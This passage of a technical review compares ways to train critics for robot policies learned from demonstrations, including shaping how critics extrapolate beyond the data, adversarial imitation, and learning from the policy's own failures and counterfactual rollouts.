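FlowDPG's results before practice are the best counterexample, because its critic learned from demonstrations and still improved the policy on both tasks. But the critic also relied on a reward model that people had trained with labelled stages. That model scored progress for every action, so the critic could learn which movements get further. When Shi and colleagues reduced the reward to final success, the only outcome label that successful demonstrations provide by themselves, the advantage over cloning disappeared.

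## The case for designing how the critic extrapolates

A trained critic has a slope outside its data even if nobody chose it. By default, that slope depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and whatever trend held at the edge of the data. Supporters of a third view prefer to choose it deliberately. They usually make the score fall with distance from the demonstrations, so that the critic's gradient leads back to situations in which the expert succeeded. They can also support this choice with evidence that the returns alone do not contain, namely that the expert could have gone elsewhere but didn't.

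### A margin for actions never shown

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this idea, with critics trained to play 42 Atari games. A human played each game between three and twelve times, and the critic learned from these recordings before any training on its own play. The temporal-difference targets used the critic's highest score among the 18 possible next actions. The human had usually tried only one of these actions in a given state, so the highest score could easily belong to an action with no data, and training would then spread that arbitrary score to earlier states.

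Hester and colleagues therefore added a margin loss,

max_a [Q(s,a) + m(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E),

where a_E is the human's action and the margin m is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the human's action scores 5 and the best alternative scores 4.5, the loss is 5.3 − 5 = 0.3. It reaches zero once every alternative scores 4.2 or less.

On the two games where Hester and colleagues removed this loss, the critic started practice with much lower scores and improved more slowly. With the loss, the critic started practice ahead of plain imitation on 31 of the 42 games. After practice, it beat the best human recording on 14 games, whereas imitation scored below the human on all of them.

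However, the margin is the same for a harmless alternative and for one that ends the game. It also gives no direction in which to change an action. Hester and colleagues left continuous actions to future work. With continuous actions, a margin that grew with distance from the recorded action a_E, such as 0.8‖a − a_E‖, would produce a slope towards that action, but following the slope would amount to behaviour cloning.

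### Values that fall with distance from the demonstrations

Luo and colleagues apply the idea to states instead of actions, in a method called Value Iteration with Negative Sampling (VINS). They reason that a state close to the expert's route but not on it probably has a lower value, since otherwise the expert would have gone there. They therefore want the value function to satisfy

V(s) = V_E(n) − λ‖s − n‖,

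where n is the demonstrated state nearest to s, V_E is the expert's value and λ sets how steeply values fall. With a reward of −1 per step, suppose the plug is 3 mm off the route, and the expert would need 40 steps from the nearest point on it. If λ is 2 per millimetre, the plug's state has a value of −40 − 6 = −46.

To train this, VINS adds random noise to a demonstrated state s to get a new state s̃, and minimises

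(V(s) − λ‖s − s̃‖ − V(s̃))²

alongside the usual temporal-difference loss. The noisy states are the negative samples. The first V comes from a slowly updated copy of the network, so the loss changes the value of the noisy state without changing that of the demonstrated one.

The loss treats s as the demonstrated state nearest to s̃. This is approximately right when states have many coordinates and the demonstrations vary in only a few directions. With 100 coordinates and five such directions, about 95% of the noise's squared length is perpendicular to the demonstrated surface, so the distance from s̃ to the surface is about 97% of the noise's length.

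VINS chooses an action by sampling random changes to the cloned policy's action, predicting the next state for each with a learned dynamics model M, and executing the action with the highest V(M(s,a)). This is a form of best-of-N, so the results do not test gradient guidance. Luo and colleagues considered following the gradient but found sampling sufficient because their actions had few dimensions. They also thought the randomness slightly reduced overfitting to errors in the model and the value function. The gradient of V(M(s,a)) depends on the slopes of both the model and the value function, so it could be wrong even with a well-designed V if the model incorrectly predicted the effect of changing the action.

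### When the slope leads home

Luo and colleagues prove that this works if small errors are correctable. From any state within a small distance ε of the demonstrated ones, some action close to the expert's must reduce that distance to at most κ times its current value, where κ < 1. A plug that has tilted slightly in the gripper may meet this condition, but one that has fallen on the floor does not. The proof also assumes that the cloned policy is nearly right in demonstrated states, that the dynamics model is accurate near those states and the cloned actions, and that all the functions involved change gradually.

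Under these assumptions, a large enough λ keeps the robot within ε of the demonstrated states. The penalty is at most λκε for the corrective action and more than λε for any action that takes the robot further than ε from those states, so the difference is at least λ(1 − κ)ε. This difference has to exceed the total effect of anything that could make leaving look better, such as landing near a more valuable part of the route, or errors in V and M. If these effects add up to at most 2 steps of value, and if κ = 0.5 and ε = 4 mm, then λ has to be at least 2/(0.5 × 4) = 1 per millimetre.

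The theorem also guarantees that, with a reward of −1 per step, the robot gets close to the goal within twice the number of steps the expert would need. The proof therefore shows that the robot returns to the expert's route, but not that it finds a better one.

Luo and colleagues tested VINS on simulated robot arms that had to pick up a box or push it to a random spot. The demonstrations were successful runs of a trained policy. The methods below had no practice, and the figures are success rates in percent:

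| Method | Pick, 100 runs | Pick, 200 runs | Push, 100 runs | Push, 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 66.8 | 82.0 | 37.3 | 51.3 |
| VINS | 75.7 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 55.2 |
| VINS without negative samples | 48.5 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 38.7 |
| VINS searching all actions | 28.5 | 43.6 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| VINS with the true dynamics | 76.3 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 63.8 |

The third row is some of the best evidence for designing the extrapolation. With 100 demonstrations of picking, guidance from an ordinary value function lowered the robot's success rate by 18 percentage points compared with cloning alone. Adding negative samples turned this loss into a gain of 9 points. The gain shrank to 2 points with 200 demonstrations, perhaps because the cloned policy then needed less correction. Luo and colleagues also kept the weight of the negative samples the same, although they suspected it should fall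 as demonstrations increase.

The last two rows show how much VINS depends on its other parts. It did far worse when it searched the whole range of actions instead of only those near the cloned one. Even with the true dynamics, searching all actions succeeded only 51.4% of the time on picking with 100 demonstrations, which is below cloning. On pushing with 200 demonstrations, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics more than tripled the gain over cloning, from 3.9 to 12.5 points. Luo and colleagues suggest improving the model by recording random actions, which would require data beyond the expert demonstrations.

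VINS also needs a meaningful measure of distance. Luo and colleagues gave the value function only some of the state's coordinates, which seemed to help it generalise. They doubt that adding random noise to camera images would work, since a noisy image may not look like what a robot slightly off its route would see. They suggest adding the noise to a learned summary of the image instead.

### Penalising unseen actions

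VINS lowers the values of unseen states but has no penalty for unseen actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do the reverse. Their method, CQL, adds to the temporal-difference loss a term

α(average Q of the actions the critic currently favours − average Q of the recorded actions),

and computes both averages in recorded states only. This lowers the score of any unseen action that starts to look good. Kumar and colleagues leave unseen states alone because temporal-difference training never asks for a score there, whereas it constantly asks for scores of unseen actions. But they acknowledge that the policy may still reach unfamiliar states when it runs.

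Luo and colleagues object that a robot that has left the expert's route needs actions the expert never took. Suppose the plug arrives perfectly centred in every recording, so the operator's sideways correction is always 0. CQL trains the critic to rate 0 as the best correction. If the robot arrives 2 mm to the right, the critic may still rate 0 highest, and its gradient then points away from the correction the robot needs. VINS gives the off-centre state a lower value, so it rates a correction of −2 mm above 0. However, its dynamics model must predict the effect of a sideways movement, which it would have to learn from other parts of the recordings.

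CQL prevents false scores from spreading during training, while VINS helps a robot recover after it has drifted. Steering a policy in unfamiliar states requires the help with recovery that VINS provides.

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL underestimates the policy's value if α is large enough, and that it exaggerates the advantage of recorded actions over the ones it penalises. To see how, suppose the critic stores a separate number for each action. If an action makes up a share p of the recordings and a share q of the actions in the first average, the loss is lowest at

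Q = y − α(q/p − 1),

where y is the usual training target. With q = 0.5, an action that makes up 90% of the recordings gains 0.44α, and one that makes up 10% loses 4α. As p approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit.

The proofs assume that the data contain every action in every recorded state, so they don't cover demonstrations with one action per state. With such demonstrations, nothing balances the first term at the unseen actions, and only the network's smoothness stops their scores from falling indefinitely. The gradient in a demonstrated state then tends to point towards the recorded action, and its size depends on α and the architecture rather than the task.

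### Choosing which unseen actions to penalise

Later methods try to apply the penalty more selectively. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit a flow model to the recorded actions and use it to calculate how densely the data cover each action the policy proposes. They multiply the penalty by

w = max(0, 1 − d/d₀),

where d is the action's density and d₀ a threshold taken from the densities of recorded actions. An action at a quarter of the threshold receives 75% of the penalty, and one above it receives none. CQL can distort the scores of recorded actions, as the 0.44α in the example shows, but this weighting leaves well-covered actions alone.

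The density model could be trained on the critic's own data even when the policy learned from a broader set, so it would detect candidates that resemble the policy's training data but not the critic's. It is less clear whether the densities would be accurate enough. In Chae and colleagues' illustration, which uses two-dimensional actions in four clusters, the flow model was much more accurate than the alternatives. With twenty demonstrations of 480-coordinate actions, a flexible model could assign almost no density to anything except the recorded actions. The weight would then be close to 1 nearly everywhere, so the penalty would no longer be selective.

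Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object to penalising an action merely because it is unseen, and instead judge it by the state it leads to. A dynamics model predicts the next state for the action and for 25 actions sampled from a cloned policy, and a value function scores all of these states. If the new action's next state scores higher than a chosen quantile of the other 25, the method raises the action's training target, and otherwise lowers it.

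Like VINS, this method judges actions by their predicted next states, but its value function has no rule for unfamiliar states, so an unseen action that leads to an unseen state can still receive an arbitrary score. Chen and colleagues prove only that their adjustment changes the critic's values by at most 2λR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward and λ is the weight of the adjustment. With γ = 0.99, that is 20,000λR. They report the best results on most tasks of a standard benchmark, whose datasets often contain mediocre behaviour to compare against.

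*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* penalises only actions that no robot could execute, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed limits. It trains the critic to give them the lowest possible return, so that scores trend downwards outside the data with little effect on the actions the robot can use. Performance fell when the penalised actions were closer to the limits. On eight maze tasks, the full method averaged 81.6 points, compared with 75.3 for the best earlier method, which was designed for reaching goals.

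Such a distant penalty can prevent runaway scores but gives little guidance for small corrections. If the score fell evenly from 0.74 in the middle of the allowed action range to 0 at 100 times the limit, it would drop by only 0.0074 between the middle and the limit, so a movement that misses the socket by a few millimetres would score almost the same as one that hits it.

### Training the slope directly

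All of these methods shape the slope indirectly, by changing scores. D'Oro and Jaśkowski train it directly, because a policy that follows the critic's gradient uses only the slope. Their bound, mentioned earlier, limits the error in the policy's update by the critic's slope error at the policy's own actions. Their method, MAGE, cannot measure that slope error because the true Q is unknown. It uses the temporal-difference error instead,

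δ = r(s,a) + γQ(s′,π(s′)) − Q(s,a),

where s′ is the next state predicted by a dynamics model. It then minimises ‖∇ₐδ‖ + 0.2|δ|. The first term makes the critic's slope match the slope of its target, which includes the predicted effect of the action on the next state. When D'Oro and Jaśkowski used this term alone, training tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions, so they added the second.

In the earlier example of correcting the plug's sideways offset, suppose the offset is 2 mm and the correction is −1 mm. A model that accurately predicts the effect of a correction gives a target slope of −0.2 there, which correctly points toward a larger correction. This slope comes from the movement's predicted consequences, not from a general preference for familiar actions.

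MAGE learned at least as fast as three comparison methods on every simulated task in the first 100,000 steps of practice. But it collected new experience throughout, so it could correct its dynamics model wherever the policy went. With demonstrations alone, the model might not learn how actions affect the next state at all, and MAGE would then train the critic to reproduce the model's wrong slope. MAGE also relies on an unpenalised critic to score the predicted next state.

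### Critics that disagree away from the data

Another way to design the slope is to train several critics on the same data and use the lowest of their scores. For example, the critics u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v, where u is speed and v is misalignment, agree on all insertions with no misalignment. Their minimum, u − 0.75|v|, keeps the slope in u, which the data determine, and replaces the arbitrary slope in v with a penalty for misalignment in either direction. This is close to what a designer would want, and it doesn't require anyone to specify where the data lie.

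Taking the minimum fails if the critics make the same mistake. The minimum of two copies of u + 0.75v is still u + 0.75v, which is as misleading as either critic alone. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) found in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* that policies got worse when the critics' slopes were closely aligned. Adding critics can partly compensate because it lowers the expected minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected minimum is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 critics and 3.0 with 500. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, An and colleagues needed 500 critics.

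The EDAC method needs fewer critics because it penalises similarity between their gradients at recorded actions, measured for each pair of critics as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With this penalty, fewer than 50 critics were enough on the hopper tasks. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents both EDAC and the simpler version without the penalty, and gives the simpler version's large ensemble as its drawback.

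EDAC does not distinguish between tangent and normal directions. It pushes all the critics' slopes apart, and only the data keep them together where the true slope is known. With one action per state, the data cannot do this, so the minimum over the critics may also penalise changes that would help. It can also miss many harmful changes, because the slopes of 50 critics differ in at most 49 directions. In at least 431 of the plug robot's 480 directions, a small change would therefore produce no disagreement and no extra penalty. The most complex system in An and colleagues' tests was a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

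An and colleagues also used that hand to test learning from human demonstrations. Their data were 25 recordings, about 5,000 steps in total, of a person turning a pen to a target orientation. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, EDAC scored 52.1, behaviour cloning scored 25.8, and the same kind of ensemble as EDAC's without the similarity penalty scored 9.5. CQL scored 35.2 in their tests, though Kumar and colleagues had reported 55.8 for one version of it.

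This suggests that a designed slope can make a critic useful with few demonstrations, but the result did not extend to the other tasks. EDAC scored 0.8 on hammering, 10.7 on opening a door and 0.1 on moving a ball. For a separate set of expert data on the pen task, *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports a score of −1.5 for EDAC and 146 for a simple method that combines the critic's gradient with cloning.

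### Steering a drifting policy back

*ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) steers a diffusion policy back to demonstrated states without estimating returns. It divides the demonstrations into phases and chooses typical states from each as targets. At each late denoising step, a dynamics model predicts the state that the estimated finished action would lead to. The method then follows the gradient that brings this state closer to the current phase's targets.

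The method intervenes only when the predicted state's distance from the targets falls between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the action is already good and guidance could only disturb it. Above the upper one, the model's prediction is extrapolation, and its gradient may be wrong. On a task with two cooperating arms, applying only the lower threshold raised success by 1.4 percentage points over no guidance, and applying both raised it by 4.4. Even a gradient designed to point toward the targets therefore seems to work best over a limited distance.

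The policies learned from between 10 and 80 demonstrations per task. The dynamics model also learned from the policy's own runs, including failures, so it knew more about mistakes than the demonstrations could show. Success rates, in percent over 2,500 runs, were:

| Task | Demonstrations | No guidance | Guidance alone | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 15 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 72.3 |
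| Placing a square nut | 30 | 56.3 | 58.4 | 73.4 |
| Two-armed transport | 10 | 46.6 | 51.4 | 70.6 |
| Hanging a tool | 80 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 24.0 |

Guidance was more useful for producing training examples than for rescuing the run in progress. Its direct gain was clearly larger than chance only on the transport task, while retraining the policy on successful guided runs produced much larger gains. With equal amounts of data, retraining on guided runs also improved the policy more than retraining on unguided ones, apparently because the guided runs contained recoveries.

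### Does a slope towards home show what is better?

One could object that a slope back to the demonstrations can only guide a policy back to them and gives no information about which new action is better. *ReGuide* comes closest to testing the effect of returning separately, because its score measures only distance from known states. Guidance alone helped little, but the policies may also have failed in ways that no single correction could repair, so the small gains do not show that returning is worthless.

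VINS's values also rise along the expert's route, so if two actions bring the plug equally close to the route, VINS gives a higher value to the one that lands further along. Its values don't show whether leaving the route would be better still. If an operator habitually detours around an obstacle that is no longer there, the states on the direct path have high true values, but VINS gives them lower estimates because no demonstration visited them. Treating unvisited states as worse is justified only if the expert considered the alternative and chose well.

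Defenders can answer that returning to demonstrated states is often what a cloned policy needs most. Park and colleagues found that policies were limited mainly by their behaviour in unfamiliar states. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, success rates rose on both tasks even though VINS did not search for a better route. If the demonstrations contain no information about better actions, a critic that rates other actions higher is likely to be wrong.

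Not all designed slopes point straight back to the demonstrations, either. The minimum of the two plug critics still favours faster insertions, and MAGE can favour an unseen correction. But both need information that demonstrations often lack. The minimum needs recorded variation in speed, and MAGE needs a model that can predict what the correction does.

The objection is strongest when the proposal policy has learned more than the critic's demonstrator showed. If the critic's demonstrations all approach the socket from the right, a score that falls with distance from them will be low for every approach from the left, including the ones that would work. With best-of-N, the robot only loses those options, but gradient guidance could pull an approach from the left towards the right-hand route and leave the arm between the two, where neither the critic nor the policy has any data.

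## The case for training the critic on the policy's own candidates

If the critic's data contain no approaches from the left, a designed slope cannot separate good ones from bad ones. Advocates of a fourth view conclude that the robot should try such approaches so that the critic can learn from the results.

The argument for training the critic on the policy's own candidates is mostly logical. The critics u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v, where u is an insertion's speed and v its misalignment, predict the same return for every recorded insertion, so more recordings of the same kind would never show which is wrong. Suppose the policy now proposes the action (0.4, 0.3), for which they predict returns of 0.625 and 0.175. If the robot executes it and the return is −0.05, this one trial shows that both critics overestimate the return for an action the critic will have to score.

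Two earlier results support training the critic on the policy's own candidates. D'Oro and Jaśkowski's bound on the error in a policy's update depends on the error in the critic's gradient at the policy's own actions. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of an algorithm on the same experience, only the copy that could try its own actions kept stable value estimates.

### Telling the expert from the policy

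The critic may not even need to know which trials succeeded. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method, GAIL, that only needs to know whether a movement came from the expert or the policy. It trains a discriminator, a critic whose output D is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the training as a loop:

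1. Run the policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the policy's.
3. Turn D into a reward, and improve the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

The discriminator maximises the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's. If a movement has probability density p under the expert and q under the policy, the best possible D is p/(p + q). With the common reward −log(1 − D), the reward for that movement is then log(1 + p/q). This is 1.61 for a movement the expert makes four times as often as the policy, and 0.22 for one the expert makes a quarter as often. The policy therefore learns to make more of the movements it has been making less often than the expert.

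GAIL runs the policy, so Simchowitz and colleagues' proof about imitators that learn from expert data alone does not apply to it. But GAIL's discriminator is of little use as a permanent critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that if the policy comes to match the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Its gradient is then zero and gives a policy no direction for improvement.

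### Separating them by irrelevant details

With few demonstrations, the discriminator's task is too easy. If there are twenty recorded actions and twenty candidates, each with 480 coordinates, a flat boundary can separate the two groups perfectly unless the points are arranged in some special way. The same is true of any other division of the forty points into two groups, so perfect separation does not show that the discriminator has found what makes an insertion work. Perfect separation also leaves the policy with almost no reward to learn from. If D is 0.001 for one candidate and 0.002 for another, their rewards differ by only 0.001.

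Camera images contain even more irrelevant differences between the policy and the expert. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) used 100 human demonstrations per task to train simulated robot arms. With GAIL, a robot learned to lift a block but failed when other objects were nearby, apparently because the discriminator recognised the expert's runs by the positions of those objects. The problem gets worse as the policy improves. At first the discriminator can identify the policy by its clumsy movements, but once the policy moves like the expert, only details such as brightness or the starting position distinguish them.

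Regularisation can reduce overfitting by making it harder for a network to memorise its training examples. Żołna, Reed and colleagues found that they had to alter the images randomly during training to prevent it. But they argue that general regularisation cannot remove a consistent difference between the two sets of images, and that it may backfire because irrelevant features are often easier to learn than relevant ones.

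Their method, TRAIL, targets the irrelevant features. It gives the discriminator early frames from expert and policy runs, before the robot has done anything useful, and reverses the training objective on these frames whenever the discriminator does at least as well as guessing. It also stops the policy's runs early, before they contain much successful behaviour, so that reaching the goal still distinguishes the expert's runs. TRAIL reached expert-level performance on four tasks. With early stopping alone, the robot failed completely at block insertion.

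Whether these remedies work may still depend on the kind of demonstration. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 policies to compare over 50 design choices, and concluded that computer-generated demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. A design that works well with computer-generated demonstrations may perform poorly with human ones.

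### Successes with the wrong label

GAIL also trains the discriminator to give low scores to the policy's successes. In Liu and colleagues' trials, 29% of the policy's resampled movements led to an insertion, and GAIL would treat these successful movements as negative examples. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) found that such mislabelled successes significantly hinder learning.

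*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) addresses this by treating the policy's runs as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) writes out the calculation. Let R be the critic's score, and let L be the average of −log(1 − R), the loss for treating a run as a failure. If a fraction η of the policy's runs succeed, and these look like the demonstrations, then

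(1 − η)L_failures = L_all runs − ηL_demonstrations.

The right-hand side requires no outcome labels, so the critic can learn from the failures without anyone identifying them.

With twenty demonstrations, this calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose η is 0.3 and the critic memorises the recordings, giving them a score of 0.999 and every run of the policy 0.001. The estimated loss on failures is then 0.001 − 0.3 × 6.9, or about −2.1, although a real loss of this kind cannot be negative. Training would push the critic to memorise even more. Engineers can stop the estimate from falling below zero, but the critic would still have learned little about which of the policy's runs succeeded. They also have to choose η, which the 2020 study set to 0.5 throughout, although a policy's real success rate changes as it learns.

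### Q-functions from the same contrast

GAIL's discriminator supplies a reward, from which the policy still has to work out long-term consequences. Two later methods learn Q(s,a) directly.

*SQIL* (2019) gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every policy step a reward of 0, then trains Q by temporal-difference learning with the target r + γV(s′), where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all actions. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)).

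In a state both the expert and the policy visit, this teaches the critic to prefer the expert's action. In a state only the policy visits, every immediate reward is 0, but actions that lead back to the demonstrated states can still have high values. Suppose γ = 0.99 and following the expert for ever is worth 100, ignoring the policy's randomness. Returning to the expert's route after ten steps is then worth about 90, and after twenty about 82. Luo and colleagues get a similar decline by assuming that value falls with distance, whereas *SQIL* learns it from transitions the robot has experienced.

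As the policy improves, its own expert-like steps enter the data with a reward of 0. If they become as common as the demonstrated ones, the average reward for an expert-like step falls to 0.5, and the contrast with other steps shrinks. *SQIL* reports that this does no harm in practice if training stops once the critic's error has converged.

*IQ-Learn* (2021) starts from the problem of finding a reward that is high for the expert and low for the policy. Solving it directly would require a new round of reinforcement learning for every reward considered. But for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward:

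r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

If Q is 0.74 and the next state is worth 0.70 on average, the reward must be 0.74 − 0.99 × 0.70, or about 0.05. *IQ-Learn* can therefore learn Q alone, since Q determines both the reward and the policy. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023), which extends the method to teams, notes that the loss is convex in Q, so training does not need GAIL's adversarial training of two networks.

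Both methods can train the critic on the policy's own candidates, but the slope it learns there still depends on the assumption that the expert's action is better. If the policy finds a faster insertion that works, *SQIL* gives it a reward of 0. Correcting this requires information about outcomes.

### Learning from failed runs

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a value function on demonstrations and a robot's own successes and failures. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed run ends with a large penalty. The value of a state therefore reflects both how likely success is and how long it should take.

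Suppose a plug has tilted and each step gives a reward of −1, so a rescue that takes 100 steps has a return of −100. A failure has a return of −1,000. If the operator always rescues the plug, the state's value under the operator's policy is −100. If the robot succeeds only 30% of the time, the value under its policy is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × (−1,000) = −730. Estimating this second value requires data from the robot's own runs.

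In each round, Amin and colleagues ran the robot, had people label the outcomes and retrained the value function on all the data for the task. They then used the value function to mark whether each recorded action had led to more progress than expected. The policy received this mark as an extra input during training, and at run time they set the mark to "positive".

For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 runs without human corrections. The success rate exceeded 90% after one round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over two. Box assembly used 600 autonomous runs and 360 with human corrections in each round. Its hourly output fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 runs each, its success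 rate rose to 97%.

It is unclear how much of these large gains came from a better critic, because the policy also learned from the new runs. The value function also scores only the robot's observations. It can score an action by the situation that follows, but it provides no gradient with respect to the action.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about the critic itself in *RoboFailAtlas*. They collected 124,354 runs by π0.5, of which 69% failed, and trained a reward model on an annotated subset. On held-out runs, it scored a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one 99.5% of the time. The best general-purpose reward model they tested reached 75%. The comparison favours their model because the test runs came from the same tasks and policy as its training data, but supporters of training the critic on the policy's own candidates want that advantage.

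Accurate predictions were not enough to improve a policy, though. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies on five tasks. A critic that scored only progress and success gave an average success rate of 40.0%, about the same as the 40.8% from the simulator's success signal. The rate rose to 50.6% when they added penalties for specific errors that the critic had learned to recognise.

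### Mistakes inside demonstrations

Human demonstrations also sometimes contain failures. An operator may miss a grasp, notice and try again. A critic trained to predict progress on such a demonstration learns to score the missed grasp as progress.

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, asked annotators to mark the moment when each correction began. Their method, ReTVL, trains the critic to give lower values near that moment than shortly before or after it. For a pair of moments with values V₊ and V₋, where the first should be higher, it minimises

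−w log σ((V₊ − V₋)/T).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. T sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference, and w gives less weight to moments further from the correction. In the parts of successful runs away from corrections, the critic learns to predict the fraction of the run completed.

Qin and colleagues trained critics on 30 annotated runs for each of four real-robot tasks. On held-out runs, one critic, ReTVL, assigned a higher value to the moment before a mistake than to the retry in 74% of comparisons. The other, their version of Amin and colleagues' value function, did so in only 30%, although it separated successful runs from failed ones perfectly. Qin and colleagues then used each critic to weight the parts of a larger dataset for behaviour cloning. ReTVL's policies succeeded in 64 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for the other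 critic and 33 for ordinary cloning. The difference between the two critics is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02).

The comparisons seem to matter more than the annotations alone. When Qin and colleagues instead lowered the progress targets around each retry by hand, the result fell from 74% to 49%. The method assumes that a retry repairs the mistake, which is not always true.

Taking examples of mistakes from the demonstrations is much cheaper than running a robot, but the mistakes are the operator's. A person may miss a grasp by a centimetre and recover, while the policy may squeeze too early and knock the object over. A handful of clean recordings may also contain no retries.

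### Different actions from the same state

When a run fails, it is often unclear which action caused the failure. If one insertion works and another fails, the cable may have been lying differently. Forked rollouts reduce this ambiguity. Liu and colleagues returned their robot to the same joint positions, replaced one second of its movement and let the unchanged policy finish the task. If the outcomes differed, the replaced movement was the most likely reason.

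*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why such pairs are informative. Suppose one action succeeds and another fails from the same state. A critic that ignores the action has to predict the same chance of success for both. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each. A critic that uses the action can bring both losses close to zero. Demonstrations with one action per state lack this contrast.

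Liu and colleagues' critic separates the effect of the state from that of the action:

Q(s,a) = σ(B(s) + A(a − a_ref)), with A(0) = 0,

where a_ref is the movement the policy predicts in that state. B covers whatever depends on the state alone, so the gradient with respect to the action comes entirely from A.

Their 270 usable trials were enough to fit only a very simple A. Its inputs were the average deviations of three arm joints instead of all 480 coordinates. A linear version, tested on forks from a moment left out of training, ranked successes above failures 74% of the time. Versions with more detailed inputs fitted the training data better but did worse on the held-out forks, at 53% to 62%. Even with direct evidence about outcomes, A therefore had a usable slope in only a few directions.

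Liu and colleagues also caution that the forks are not exact counterfactuals, because they did not restore the phone and cable to the same position. Only 103 of the 270 trials used the policy's own candidates, and the rest used random offsets or an operator's movements.

### Are the policy's own failures enough?

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested how much the source of failures matters. They studied world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions and, in some cases, how valuable those results will be. One released model gave values above 0.5 to 79% of the action sequences that had failed when executed. Its average value was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for successes.

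Their method, CureWM, starts from successful demonstrations and alters the actions from a chosen point, for example by releasing an object early or tilting the wrist. Xu, Hu and colleagues executed each altered sequence to see whether it failed, then trained the model on the results. To compare sources of failure, they trained one model on 140 counterfactual failures of this kind and another on 140 new failures by the policy. Both had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successful altered runs and the same number of training steps. These are their average values on 484 held-out counterfactual failures and the matching successes:

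| Added training data | Value of failures | Value of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the official data | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Fresh policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Counterfactual failures | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's failures lowered all of the model's values, while training on counterfactual failures mostly lowered its values for actions that failed. This seems to be evidence against training a critic on the policy's own candidates.

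Xu, Hu and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they say explicitly that the comparison does not show policy failures to be ineffective in general. Only 69 of the 140 policy failures had a recorded success from the same starting point, and in those pairs the actions differed from the first step. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures, so the shared beginnings may not explain the whole gap.

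The held-out failures came from the same kinds of alteration as the counterfactual training data. A critic that has to score a policy's candidates should also be tested on that policy's failures, where the result might be different. When Xu, Hu and colleagues left one kind of alteration out of training, the improvement carried over unevenly. For wrist tilts, the share of failures with values above 0.5 rose from 58% to 70% in one of two test groups. Counterfactual training may not help if a policy fails in a way that nobody thought to simulate.

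The study also directly tests treating every departure from the expert as bad, as *SQIL* does. When Xu, Hu and colleagues labelled all altered runs as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, the gap was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for correct labels and the same training procedure. However, better values did not clearly improve control, since using the model to choose the best of several candidates had no statistically established benefit.

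The most useful data for guidance would probably combine the two approaches by comparing several of the policy's own candidates at states the policy reaches.

### What the evidence costs

Such comparisons become rarer as a policy improves. If it succeeds with probability p from a given state, two independent attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 41% when p is 29%, but only 6% when p is 97%. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran 8,000 simulated episodes to collect fresh failures and obtained 238, most of them on two of ten tasks. Their altered demonstrations produced 242 failures in 822 training records. A policy that almost never succeeds has the opposite problem, because a critic can fit its runs nearly perfectly by giving everything a low score.

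Runs on real robots take a lot of time. If each of Amin and colleagues' 960 box-assembly runs had used the full ten minutes the task allows, one round would have taken 160 robot-hours. People also had to label outcomes and reset the scene. Software can do some of this work, though less accurately. In *RoboFailAtlas*, a language model's annotations agreed with a human reference 82% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

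Deliberately trying bad movements can also damage equipment. Liu and colleagues limited their random offsets to three joints and discarded every run in which an operator had intervened. This is sensible, but if operators step in to prevent damage, discarding those runs removes from the critic's data the movements that most need low scores.

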